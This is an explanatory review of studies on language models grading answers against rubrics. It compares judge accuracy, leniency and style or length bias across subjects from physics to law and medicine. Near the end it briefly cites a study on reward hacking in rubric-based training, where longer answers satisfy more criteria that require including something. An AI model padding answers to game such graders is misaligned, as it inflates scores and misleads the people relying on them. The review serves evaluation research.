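In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median verdict of three judges was 12.8 points less accurate than the best judge's verdict on the ELLIPSE essays. With four judges, the median can fall between two different verdicts, so the scoring software needs a tie rule. Such ties occurred in 38.6% of cases on ELLIPSE and 7.8% on RiceChem, a set of chemistry answers. A lenient tie rule could therefore raise essay scores more than chemistry scores.

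### Debate without logs

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts on LLMBar for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. The gain was only 0.5 to 5.0 points when the judges came from the same family or were both among the strongest.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from the debate. When the harness could not read a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. It did not save the raw replies or record which verdicts it had failed to read.

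Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, but the harness can't parse 40% of its first-round replies and records them as answer A, which is correct half the time. The recorded accuracy in the first round is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. If the harness can parse every reply in the second round, recorded accuracy rises to 80% even if the judge changes none of its answers.

The logs needed to tell how often this happened are missing, so Yang and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. They recommend that researchers save the raw replies, every intermediate verdict and a record of whether the software could read it. Even if researchers keep these logs, a gain might mean only that the weaker judge copied the stronger one.

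### Formulas, units and code

After the harness extracts an answer, it may need to check whether the answer means the same as the one in the key. If this check is wrong more often in one subject than another, it creates a false difference between their scores.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest difference, from a test of three checkers that compare answers using fixed rules. Nearly every answer the checkers accepted was correct, but they rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. On four mathematics datasets, the Hugging Face checker accepted 88% to 95% of one model's correct answers. On a dataset covering broader subjects, including physics and finance, it accepted only 47% of the same model's correct answers, and the other two checkers accepted 35% and 58%.

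Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly in both mathematics and the broader subjects. With the Hugging Face checker's average rates, it would score about 56% in mathematics and 28% in the others, and the checker would account for the entire gap. But the datasets differ in many ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from units or formulas.

Small differences in formatting can also lead checkers to reject correct answers. *TinyV*, a study of such rejections in mathematics, gives the example of an answer with ∞ where the key had +∞. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote mathematical answers without changing their meaning and found that four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end, caused 93.0% of one checker's failures. The checkers' acceptance rates for scientific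 notation, which is common in physics and chemistry, ranged from 0% to 100%.

Another of Xin's checkers allowed an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. This tolerance may be reasonable for a physical measurement but not for an exact count. The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers, although it was right about all the others. A harness that counts these missing verdicts as wrong answers lowers the model's score because of a software fault.

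Language models that check answers are more flexible, but they also vary by subject. In *VerifyBench*, Li and colleagues report the share of correct answers that each checker recognised:

| Checker | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained to check answers | 54.1% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, a general model | 76.2% | 97.3% | 61.8% | 67.0% |

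The first checker would make a model look worse at mathematics than it is, and the second would do the same mainly in chemistry and biology. Both did well in physics, so the formulas and units common in that subject do not always cause more errors.

A change of checker can also reverse a ranking within one subject. In *QCBench* (2025), a benchmark of quantitative chemistry, GPT-oss-120B led DeepSeek-R1 by 40.1% to 38.4% when the software compared numbers approximately. With an xVerify model as the checker, both scores rose and DeepSeek-R1 led by 42.7% to 41.9%. *QCBench* attributes such gains partly to models correcting their own work, but a more lenient checker could also explain them. For example, xVerify accepted −34.2 where the key had 34.2. *QCBench* defends that verdict, but a wrong sign in chemistry is often a real mistake.

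Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers in mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while tests of computer code err mostly by accepting faulty programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. A model that is equally good at mathematics and programming could therefore appear better at programming.

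## Comparisons with expert marks in different subjects

When experts and a judge have marked the same answers, researchers can measure how far the judge's marks differ from the experts' in each subject. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) collected expert marks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting for *ProfBench*.

### ProfBench

Thirty-eight professionals wrote 80 tasks, 20 per subject, like those they might give a junior colleague. One physics task asks for a ratio in a theory of axions, which are hypothetical particles. One finance task asks for a memo on how a vaccination fund raises money from investors. The expert who wrote each task also wrote 15 to 59 criteria for it, then marked answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 yes or no on each criterion. This produced 7,347 marks.

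Other experts in the same subjects marked 1,127 of the pairs again. The marks agreed very closely (Fleiss' kappa = .912), but that figure covers all four subjects together.

Wang and colleagues then tested dozens of models as judges on half of the data. Each judge read one answer and one criterion, without the original task, and replied Yes or No. Asking for True or False instead lowered the result by 2.2 points, and asking for 1 or 0 lowered it by 4.5.

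The table gives the macro-F1 of four judges against the experts' marks:

| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 |

Stronger judges did much better in physics and consulting but no better in chemistry and finance, where the small Llama model slightly beat GPT-5. No judge scored above 70.2 in chemistry. A lack of subject knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the low figures in those two subjects. The judges may interpret the criteria differently from the experts, or some criteria may be faulty.

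One chemistry example supports the second possibility. The criterion required an answer to identify "the mechanism of the ylide formation as SN2 substitution" (an ylide is a reactive intermediate). The judge marked the criterion as not met, on the grounds that the SN2 step makes a salt and a base then removes a proton from the salt to form the ylide. Wang and colleagues count this as the judge's error, but the judge's description of the mechanism is the textbook one. In another chemistry example, the judge was clearly wrong to fail an answer for not naming diethyl ether as the solvent, because the answer had named it elsewhere as the main solvent for every step.

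Careless marking by the experts is a weaker explanation, because a kappa of .912 means that two experts disagreed on only about 4% of the pairs. But a faulty criterion would not lower kappa if all the experts applied it as written.

### Low scores and high agreement in physics

Wang and colleagues also had models answer the tasks, and used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to grade the answers. It agreed with the experts about as closely as GPT-5 did in both physics and chemistry.

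| Subject | GPT-5's macro-F1 as a judge | GPT-5's score as an answering model | Criteria that o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 met, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 90.2 | 49.3 | 40.3% |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 70.6 | 59.4% |
| Finance | 69.4 | 63.7 | 39.1% |
| Consulting | 80.9 | 80.0 | 56.5% |

Physics has the lowest score and the highest agreement between judge and experts, so judge error is a weaker explanation for the score there than in chemistry. If answers meet about 40% of the physics criteria, a macro-F1 of 90.2 means that the judge and experts disagree on roughly 9% to 10% of them. Even if every disagreement went the same way, judge error could have changed the share of met criteria by at most about ten points. In chemistry, a macro-F1 of 68.2 implies disagreement on roughly 25% to 31% of the criteria, so the change could be much larger.

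The last column is better evidence because it doesn't rely on a model judge. Experts found that the share of criteria that answers met was 19 percentage points lower in physics than in chemistry.

The finance results are harder to interpret. By the experts' marks, answers did about as badly in finance as in physics, yet GPT-5 scored 14 points higher in finance. Part of the reason may be that the tasks became easier. The experts marked answers from models that had worked with full source documents, some of them hundreds of pages long, and later cut these documents down to the most relevant pages. Documents matter most in finance, where o3's score fell by 17.5 points without them, compared with 6.2 in physics. However, a judge that was lenient on finance would produce the same pattern, and *ProfBench* reports the direction of the judges' errors by answering model but not by subject.

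The base rate, or share of criteria that answers meet, can't explain the differences in macro-F1 here, although it affects many measures of agreement. Physics and finance have almost the same base rate, but GPT-5's macro-F1 differs by 21 points between them. A judge that correctly marks 80% of the met criteria and 80% of the unmet ones has a macro-F1 of about .80 whether the base rate is 40% or 60%. At a base rate of 10%, its macro-F1 would fall to .66.

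The base rate matters more for interpreting the scores. Wang and colleagues chose not to make the subjects equally difficult, so a score of 40% in physics depends both on how hard the physicists made their tasks and on how good the models are at physics.

*ProfBench* sorts its criteria into retrieving information, reasoning and style, and GPT-5's macro-F1 on these types was 78.3, 76.7 and 79.1 respectively. These scores are too close for a different mix of the three types to explain the gap between subjects, but the room that criteria leave for interpretation could still contribute. For example, a physics criterion that requires the value 65/4 leaves less room than a finance criterion that requires a statement about the cost-effectiveness of vaccines.

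### Bias towards particular models

A judge may also favour answers from certain models, such as those from its own company. For each answering model $m$, Wang and colleagues average the difference between the judge's verdict and the expert's over all $N$ criteria, counting a met criterion as 1 and an unmet one as 0. The bias index is the gap between the most and least favoured models:

$$b_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(c_i^{\text{judge}} - c_i^{\text{expert}}\right), \qquad \text{bias index} = \max_m b_m - \min_m b_m$$

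GPT-5 at high effort scored o3 1.0 percentage point too high, DeepSeek-R1 0.8 points too low and Grok 4 1.3 points too low. Its index is 2.3, the gap between the highest and lowest of these errors. GPT-4.1-nano has an index of 13.8 because it scored o3 14.5 points too low and Grok 4 only 0.7 points too low. Wang and colleagues subtract the index from macro-F1 to choose a judge.

The index doesn't measure severity that applies to all the models. A small Nemotron model from Nvidia marked all three models down by 26.5 to 30.0 points, so its index is only 3.5. Leaving out shared severity is reasonable for ranking models, but a low index doesn't show that the marks are at the right level or that the judge is equally severe in every subject.

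### Different reasoning effort by subject

The effect of raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high varied by subject. Its macro-F1 rose from 86.0 to 89.5 in physics, from 67.2 to 68.9 in chemistry, from 79.0 to 80.8 in consulting and from 72.4 to 80.8 on style criteria, but fell from 72.1 to 69.7 in finance. Wang and colleagues therefore used high effort for physics, chemistry and style, and low effort for everything else.

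With this mixture, macro-F1 minus the bias index was 78.2, compared with 76.7 for low effort throughout and 75.4 for high effort throughout. Most of the advantage over high effort comes from a smaller bias index (0.5 versus 3.0). The mixture was chosen using the same data used to evaluate it, so its advantage might be smaller on new tasks.

Because of the mixture, physics and finance answers also no longer go through the same grading procedure. Averaged over the three answering models, gpt-oss-120b was about 1.5 points more lenient at high effort than at low effort. This difference is much smaller than the 14-point gap between GPT-5's physics and finance scores, and it is in the wrong direction to explain that gap.

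The final judge disagreed with the experts on roughly a fifth of the criteria, but these errors largely cancelled out in the totals. Its overall scores for o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were within 0.7 to 1.3 points of the experts' scores.

### Three formats within physics

A subject label can hide large differences between types of assessment. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared judges with human markers on structured questions, essays and plots, all in physics. The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, although only the first three could mark plots. The table shows the results when the judges had no model solution or marking scheme:

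| Format | Material | Rank correlation with human marks | Human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | .61 to .69 | the people who set the questions |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 answers by GPT-3.5 | .72 to .85 | three, who all agreed on 76.7% of answers |
| Essays | 55 scripts of five short essays | −.01 to .15 | five, with an average rank correlation of .05 |
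| Plots | 1,400 plots from 100 submissions | .84 to .91 | three, who differed by 2.4 to 5.2 marks out of 70 on average |

With the correct solution in the prompt, the correlations on school and textbook questions rose to between .82 and .89. Yeadon and colleagues also supplied false solutions, such as one with an answer ten times too large. The average error of the judges' combined mark rose from 12.7% of the available marks without a solution to 31.6% with a false one. The judges marked correct answers far too harshly, but the rank correlation with human marks was .77, so their marks still separated many good answers from bad ones.

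On essays, the judges gave an average mark of 52.4 without guidance, compared with 66.3 from the human markers. Adding five example scripts with their marks raised the judges' average to 64.0 and reduced the average error of their combined mark from 13.4 to 3.2, less than the 6.8 by which two human markers typically differed. The judges' marks were then close to the right level overall, but their rank correlation with the human average was only .03, so they showed almost nothing about which essays were better. The spread of the human marks implies that giving every script the same average mark would have produced an error of only about 2.3.

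The answers also differ in ways other than format. Language models wrote all the answers to the structured questions, while both students and models produced the essays and plots. For the plots, the judges saw the notebook leading up to each image, while the human markers saw compiled PDF files. These differences probably don't explain the gap between essays and the other formats, because the gap is so large. The judges aren't necessarily bad at essays, though, since the human markers hardly agreed on them either.

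### How unreliable marks lower agreement

If the reference marks contain random errors, even a perfect judge will disagree with them. For correlations, the usual formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_J R_H}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free scores would have, and $R_J$ and $R_H$ are the reliabilities of the judge's scores and the human marks. Reliability is the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences between answers. Averaging over $k$ markers raises it from $R_1$, the reliability of one marker, to

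$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

For the physics essays, $R_1$ was only .035, so the average of five markers has a reliability of about .15. Even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only $\sqrt{.15}$, or .39. Among judges given no guidance, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest correlation, .154, but the interval runs from −.10 to .39, so it could be unable to rank these essays at all or could rank them almost perfectly.

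Law markers are more reliable, though they still disagree widely. Nagl and colleagues had three reviewers independently mark each of 45 solutions to German law cases. The highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points, so roughly one reviewer in three would put a solution worth 55 below the pass mark of 50.

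The average of three reviewers' marks had a reliability of .84, so even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about .92. GPT-5.4-mini, the main judge, reached .76. Its average mark was almost the same as the reviewers', but its mark for a typical solution differed from their average by 10.8 points. Noise in the human marks can explain only part of that difference, because the judge's correlation was well below .92.

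Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a judge could replace one of the five people who did the blind reviews. A judge succeeds against a reviewer if it matches the other reviewers at least as well as that person does, with an allowance in the judge's favour. It passes the test if it succeeds against at least half of the five. On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed by succeeding against three reviewers, and four other judges failed. The result is very uncertain because there were so few reviewers, and the interval for GPT-5.4-mini's success rate runs from 15% to 95%.

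On solutions written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini did not succeed against any reviewer, and the correlation between its marks and the reviewers' average fell to .64. This matters because the benchmark is mainly meant to rank language models.

A language model can be better at ranking other models than at marking their individual answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), GPT-5.4 ranked the models in nearly the same order as human markers did, with a rank correlation of .88. Its agreement with human markers on individual answers had a quadratic-weighted kappa of .635, and its marks were too low overall.

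### Judges and experts on equal terms

When experts disagree, it is fairer to test whether a judge agrees with an expert as well as another expert does. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested this in law and finance. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria written by professionals. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and several judges marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

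| Grader | Average kappa with an expert | Average macro-F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .605 | .802 |
| o4-mini | .603 | .801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .535 | .765 |
| Another expert | .589 | .813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The models' agreement with the experts was slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1.

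A simple model can convert kappa into error rates. If answers meet half of the criteria and two graders make independent mistakes at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the expected kappa between them is $(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$. A kappa of .589 between two equally good experts then implies that each is wrong about 12% of the time. O4-mini's .603 implies an error rate of about 11%, and a judge that never made a mistake would reach only .77 against the same experts. If judges and experts share some misreadings, the true error rates are higher.

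*PRBench* gives these figures for law and finance combined, so they do not show whether the judges were equally accurate in both. The highest scores were almost identical, .50 in law and .51 in finance, but harsher grading in one subject could hide a real difference in the quality of the answers.

Many studies make the comparison less fairly. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, points out that researchers often compare the model with the average or majority of several experts, but compare the experts only with one another. An average is a more reliable standard than one expert's marks. In a 1968 study cited in the review, 17 American law professors marked the same essays. A single professor's marks had a reliability of .58, compared with .96 for the average of all 17.

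The difference can reverse a conclusion. In one study of US legal research that Nagl reviews, judges had a kappa of .71 to .73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys had a kappa of .64 with each other, which makes the judges look better. But under the simple model above, an attorney with a kappa of .64 with each colleague is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority of three such attorneys is wrong 2.8% of the time. A fourth attorney of the same quality would have a kappa of about .76 with that majority, slightly higher than the judges had.

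### Topics within a software course

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed 3,041 answers by 79 students to 50 questions in software engineering courses at a Spanish university. An instructor had marked each answer from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then marked the same answers with the instructor's ideal answer in the prompt. The three models' marks correlated similarly with the instructor's (.785 to .815), but on average DeepSeek's were 0.55 points lower than the instructor's, Qwen's were 1.28 points higher, and Gemini's were almost the same.

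How harshly DeepSeek graded also depended on the topic. On average, its marks were 1.16 points below the instructor's on software architecture and 0.32 points above them on Spring Boot, a framework for building web applications. If the instructor's averages for the two topics had been equal, DeepSeek's average would have been about 1.5 points higher on Spring Boot.

The Spring Boot result looks like a judge-by-subject interaction, but the instructor may have contributed to it. Qwen's marks on this topic were 2.27 points above the instructor's, which made it about one point more lenient than usual. DeepSeek, from a different company, was 0.87 points more lenient than usual. With only one human mark per answer, it is impossible to tell whether the two judges share a weakness on Spring Boot or the instructor marked the topic strictly. The topic also had only five questions, so one unusual ideal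 answer could have had a large effect.

All three judges agreed with the instructor most closely on software testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that procedural knowledge is easier to grade than design reasoning, which fits the result for architecture. The judges' separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology do little to explain the difference, because they correlated with one another at .82 to .99, a strong halo effect.

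For answers that the instructor gave 0 to 2 marks, the instructor pointed out a misconception 31.5% of the time, while the judges did so 5% to 7% of the time. The judges mostly listed what was missing. These percentages are approximate because Zhao and colleagues identified misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect".

### Medicine and the choice of reference

Medical studies from 2026 show how much the choice of reference can change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is very easy when experts disagree. On a yes-or-no question, for example, any verdict will then do so.

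*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 answers to questions that lacked important details. All four judges accepted more answers than the stricter clinician did. This alone is weak evidence of leniency, because a judge halfway between two clinicians would also accept more answers than the stricter one. The researchers conclude that the judges were too permissive in this sample, mainly on cases where the clinical information did not determine an answer, but they say the finding needs replication.

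Agreement also varies widely between criteria in the same medical task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested language models as judges of replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Gemini had a kappa of .75 with the human consensus, Qwen .68 and Kimi .56. The majority vote of the three reached .74, no better than Gemini alone. For that vote, kappa was .97 on whether a reply failed to refer the user to help and .34 on whether it embellished the user's beliefs. A judge would therefore look far more reliable on a medical benchmark with many criteria like the first than on one with many like the second.

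Some research relies on model judges in fields where no expert has checked their grades. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. In machine learning, human experts approved 84% of the rubrics and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the research goals. A jury of models graded the plans for medicine and for recent papers in eight subjects, including physics and economics. The reported improvements were 12% to 22%, but if all the models in a jury make the same mistake in a subject, their agreement cannot reveal it.

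### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can also put two subjects in the wrong order. In *Reliability without Validity*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement was higher on JudgeBench (96.4%) than on RewardBench (95.6%), but its kappa was lower (.841 against .898). For the paper's 21 judges, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points on MT-Bench, but by much less on other benchmarks.

The large gap on MT-Bench seems to come from unbalanced labels, although the study attributes it to balanced ones. If two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is only 50%. The figures for Gemini imply chance agreement of about 69%, which requires one verdict to be much more common than the others.

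Kappa and correlation also depend on which answers the researchers chose. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against treating a reliability figure as a property of the judge, because it depends partly on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose human marks have random errors with a standard deviation of 8 in both physics and history. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 15 in physics and 8 in history, the marks have a reliability of .78 in physics and .50 in history. A judge that measured true quality perfectly in both subjects would correlate with the human marks at .88 in physics and .71 in history.

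### What two subjects must have in common

In one German study in Nagl's review, GPT-5 had a sample solution and a marking scheme, and its weighted kappa with human marks was .91 in public law and .60 in criminal law. The 16 public-law scripts came from a timed mock exam marked by an instructor, while the 71 criminal-law scripts were take-home work marked by research assistants. GPT-5 may be better at grading public law, but any of these differences could have produced the gap.

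A fair comparison of a judge's accuracy in two subjects needs the following to match, or needs the analysis to allow for the difference:

- the number of independent markers per answer, their expertise, and the rule for combining their marks
- the markers' agreement with one another, measured separately in each subject
- the spread of quality among the answers, and the share of criteria that they meet
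- the format of the task, the length of the answers, and whether students or models wrote them
- the type, number and precision of the criteria, and the scale
- the grading prompt and harness, including any model solution and the judge's reasoning effort
- the number of separate questions, since many answers to five questions still sample only five questions

Researchers should also report the judge's average signed error in each subject, because macro-F1, kappa and correlation can't show whether a judge is strict in physics and lenient in chemistry.

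Experts' strictness is much harder to match across subjects. In *ProfBench*, physicists marked physics and finance professionals marked finance. If the physicists were stricter, a judge that copied both groups perfectly would have no error in either subject but would still reproduce the difference in strictness. Comparing a judge with expert marks can test whether it applies each field's standard, but not whether the standards are equally demanding, because few people are qualified to mark both subjects.

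## Experiments that change an answer's style but not its correctness

Expert marks cannot reveal whether the experts in two subjects are equally strict. Experiments on style avoid this problem by comparing each answer with itself. Researchers rewrite an answer in another style without changing what it claims, and the same judge grades both versions with the same grading prompt. In the notation of the first section, the grades of the original $a$ and the rewrite $a'$ differ by

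$$X_{a'} - X_a = (Q_{a'} - Q_a) + (B_{a'} - B_a) + (e_{a'} - e_a)$$

Here $B$ combines the interactions that involve the answer, and $e$ is noise. If the rewrite has the same quality as the original, the first bracket is zero. The noise averages out over many answers, and the remaining difference is the judge's reaction to style. No human has to mark the answers. But the judge's severity also cancels out, so the design can't detect a judge that takes ten marks off every physics answer.

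In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also define a judge as unbiased if its expected score stays the same when a rewrite preserves the answer's facts and logic. Human raters confirmed that two of their rewrites, slight lengthening and a more scholarly tone, preserved the answers' quality.

### When style is part of the mark

The first bracket isn't zero if the rubric rewards style. Park and Han's essay rubric gave 10 of its 100 points for spelling and 5 for register, so an essay rewritten in slang should lose marks under it. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) likewise distinguish a language test, where spelling and sentence structure matter, from their own test of skills such as teamwork, where they don't.

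Rewriting an answer can also change its content by accident. When Deng and colleagues altered students' science answers, automatic synonym replacement harmed grading more than typing errors did. In the wrongly failed answers they examined, the new words had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in confident and cautious versions. Six judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed them and consistently favoured the confident versions. Native versus non-native style had smaller effects that varied by judge.

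Software rated both versions as almost identical in meaning to the originals. But in one example, a statement that papers in different styles "also differ" in content became "invariably differ" in the confident version and "tend also to differ" in the cautious one. These are different claims, and a reviewer could reasonably assess them differently. The cautious papers also had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. Part of the gap could therefore be a penalty for unusually heavy hedging.

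### Mathematics, programming and essays

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) compared the effect of style in three subjects. They wrote a correct answer in standard academic English to each of 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming questions and 20 essay prompts on social topics. They then made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. One informal solution begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

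Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two older open models, each graded the 60 originals and 180 rewrites from 1 to 10, for 480 grades in total. The grading prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

Both judges still marked the rewritten essays down:

| Change to the essay | Average points lost, Llama | Average points lost, Qwen |
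|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |

All six losses were statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language also varied little between essays. The reported figures imply that at least 16 of the 20 lost exactly two points.

In mathematics and programming, the three styles changed Llama's grades by an average of only about 0.07 points and Qwen's by 0.13. The only significant effect was Qwen's 0.40-point penalty for non-native phrasing in mathematics, which was larger than its penalty for grammar errors in essays.

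Llama's penalty for informal language was 1.55 points larger in essays than in mathematics, with a standard error of about 0.32, so the difference is too large to be noise. If a quarter of students wrote informally in both subjects, Llama's penalties would lower the average essay grade by about 0.5 points and the average mathematics grade by about 0.1.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that prompt instructions can't fully override a bias the models learned in training. The instruction did not remove the penalty, but the experiment didn't test the models without that instruction, so the penalty might have been much larger if the prompt had not mentioned style.

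The essay result also depends on whether the rewrites preserved the arguments. The research team itself assigned one human score per question and applied it to every version. Independent markers who saw only the rewrites might have found some arguments less clear or less complete.

### Objective subjects or a lack of room?

Jadhav and colleagues attribute the contrast to a "subjectivity gradient", in which style matters more when grading requires more judgement. They recommend limiting automated grading to objective assessments. Their mathematics results only weakly support that advice, because both judges gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks.

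A ceiling prevents grades from rising, but it can also hide a fall. Suppose a scale records any opinion above 10 as 10, and informal language lowers a judge's opinion of an answer from 12 to 10.5. The recorded grade stays at 10. If the judge's opinion of an essay fell from 8.5 to 7, the grade would show the full loss of 1.5 points.

The judges' mathematics grades also had almost no correlation with the human scores (.00 for Llama and −.04 for Qwen). The human scores ranged only from 7 to 10 across the study, which limits any correlation, but a judge that misses differences in quality that people see may miss differences in style for the same reason. Llama's grades for informal mathematics answers fell by only 0.35 points on average, but the standard deviation of the change was about 1.35, so at least one grade must have changed by two points or more.

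Programming provides better evidence of fair grading. The judges' grades correlated with the human scores at about .48, so the judges distinguished between answers, yet style had almost no effect on the grades. However, code has to keep its syntax to work, so changing its style can alter little beyond names, comments and explanations. An essay is almost all prose, so the same instruction to make an answer informal changes much more of it.

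All the original answers were also correct. A fairer comparison would include partly correct answers in every subject, with grades near the middle of the scale and roughly equal amounts of prose.

A larger experiment shows how easy material can hide differences. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven judges 2,092 pairs of answers from medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. One answer in each pair contained a planted error. The experiment also included versions in which both answers had a more polished style, and others in which the wrong answer was padded to about twice its length. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most measures.

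The differences were much larger on 245 difficult items. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly both before and after polishing on 73.9% of them, but the equivalent figure for padding was only 32.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% on both tests. Li and colleagues chose these items because at least one of the seven judges had made a mistake on them, so the figures exaggerate how often judges fail on ordinary answers. The figures also combine all six fields, so they don't show whether padding had more effect in law than in mathematics.

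Xu and colleagues found that unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable ones raised them. Score ceilings may also explain part of this difference, because the original answers came from strong models and many may already have scored near the maximum.

### Weak language in physics and bad spelling in prose

Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, found a link between language and grading errors in physics, a subject with definite right answers. They used 116 short answers in which ninth-grade pupils in Hamburg explained why one astronaut in space can't hear another shout until their helmets touch. An expert had scored each answer for understanding, from 0 to 2, and separately for vocabulary and sentence structure, ignoring spelling and punctuation.

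GPT-4.1 scored the pupils' understanding too low in 23.0% of its gradings and too high in 4.5%, compared with 15.0% and 10.6% for GPT-5-mini. Among pupils with the same expert score for understanding, both models and nine older kinds of scoring software underestimated those with weaker language more often. Each point lower on the five-level language scale raised the odds of underestimation by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9.

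This result is observational, since nobody rewrote the explanations. The association was statistically significant for only five of the eleven systems. All eleven graded the same explanations and were compared with the same expert's scores, so their agreement on its direction is weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be. Pupils with better language also tended to understand more, so errors in the expert's scores could create part of the association. A second expert agreed closely on a third of the sample, so such errors are less likely to explain much of it. The study is still a good reason to doubt that a judge is safe to use just because the subject is objective, since a physics explanation is written in prose, like an essay.

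Prose answers don't always lose many points for style, either. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 short answers to a test of personal and professional skills, then rescored them with a system built on GPT-5-series models. Randomly changing 30% of the characters, which makes a sentence barely legible, lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a scale of 1 to 5. Changing 50% lowered it to 1.70. The judge in this system looks for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a statistical model trained on human ratings turns its findings into a score. This setup and the newer models may each explain some of the difference from Jadhav and colleagues' essay results.

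Evidence on dialect is harder to apply to grading. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested ten reward models, which score text to help train other models. They mostly gave higher scores to words found only in a dialect, such as African American English, than to words found only in standard American English. But the models scored individual words, and they could score an essay in dialect quite differently.

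### Longer answers

Adding words without adding content has no consistent effect. In Walsh and Ivan's test, restating the scenario made answers 77% longer and left the average score unchanged, while repeating the whole answer lowered the average score by 0.29 points. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred answers expanded with filler, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. *Reliability without Validity* found very little length bias in any of its 21 judges on MT-Bench, but its researchers warn that the result may not hold for other rubrics and tasks.

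A correlation between length and score is weak evidence of bias, because complete answers tend to be longer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered and graded 24 Taiwanese exam questions in eight subjects. Among answers to the same question, length and score typically had a rank correlation of .60 to .74. Yet Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and earned almost the same average score (.875 of full marks, compared with .868). Lin concludes that the models gave marks for completeness rather than length. That is plausible, but the two models' answers also differed in content, so a small reward for length could have offset slightly weaker content in Sonnet's answers.

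Longer answers can also score higher because of how the rubric is written. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer answers met more of the criteria that require including something, but not more of those that require leaving something out. Grading may therefore favor length more in subjects whose rubrics mostly list things to mention.

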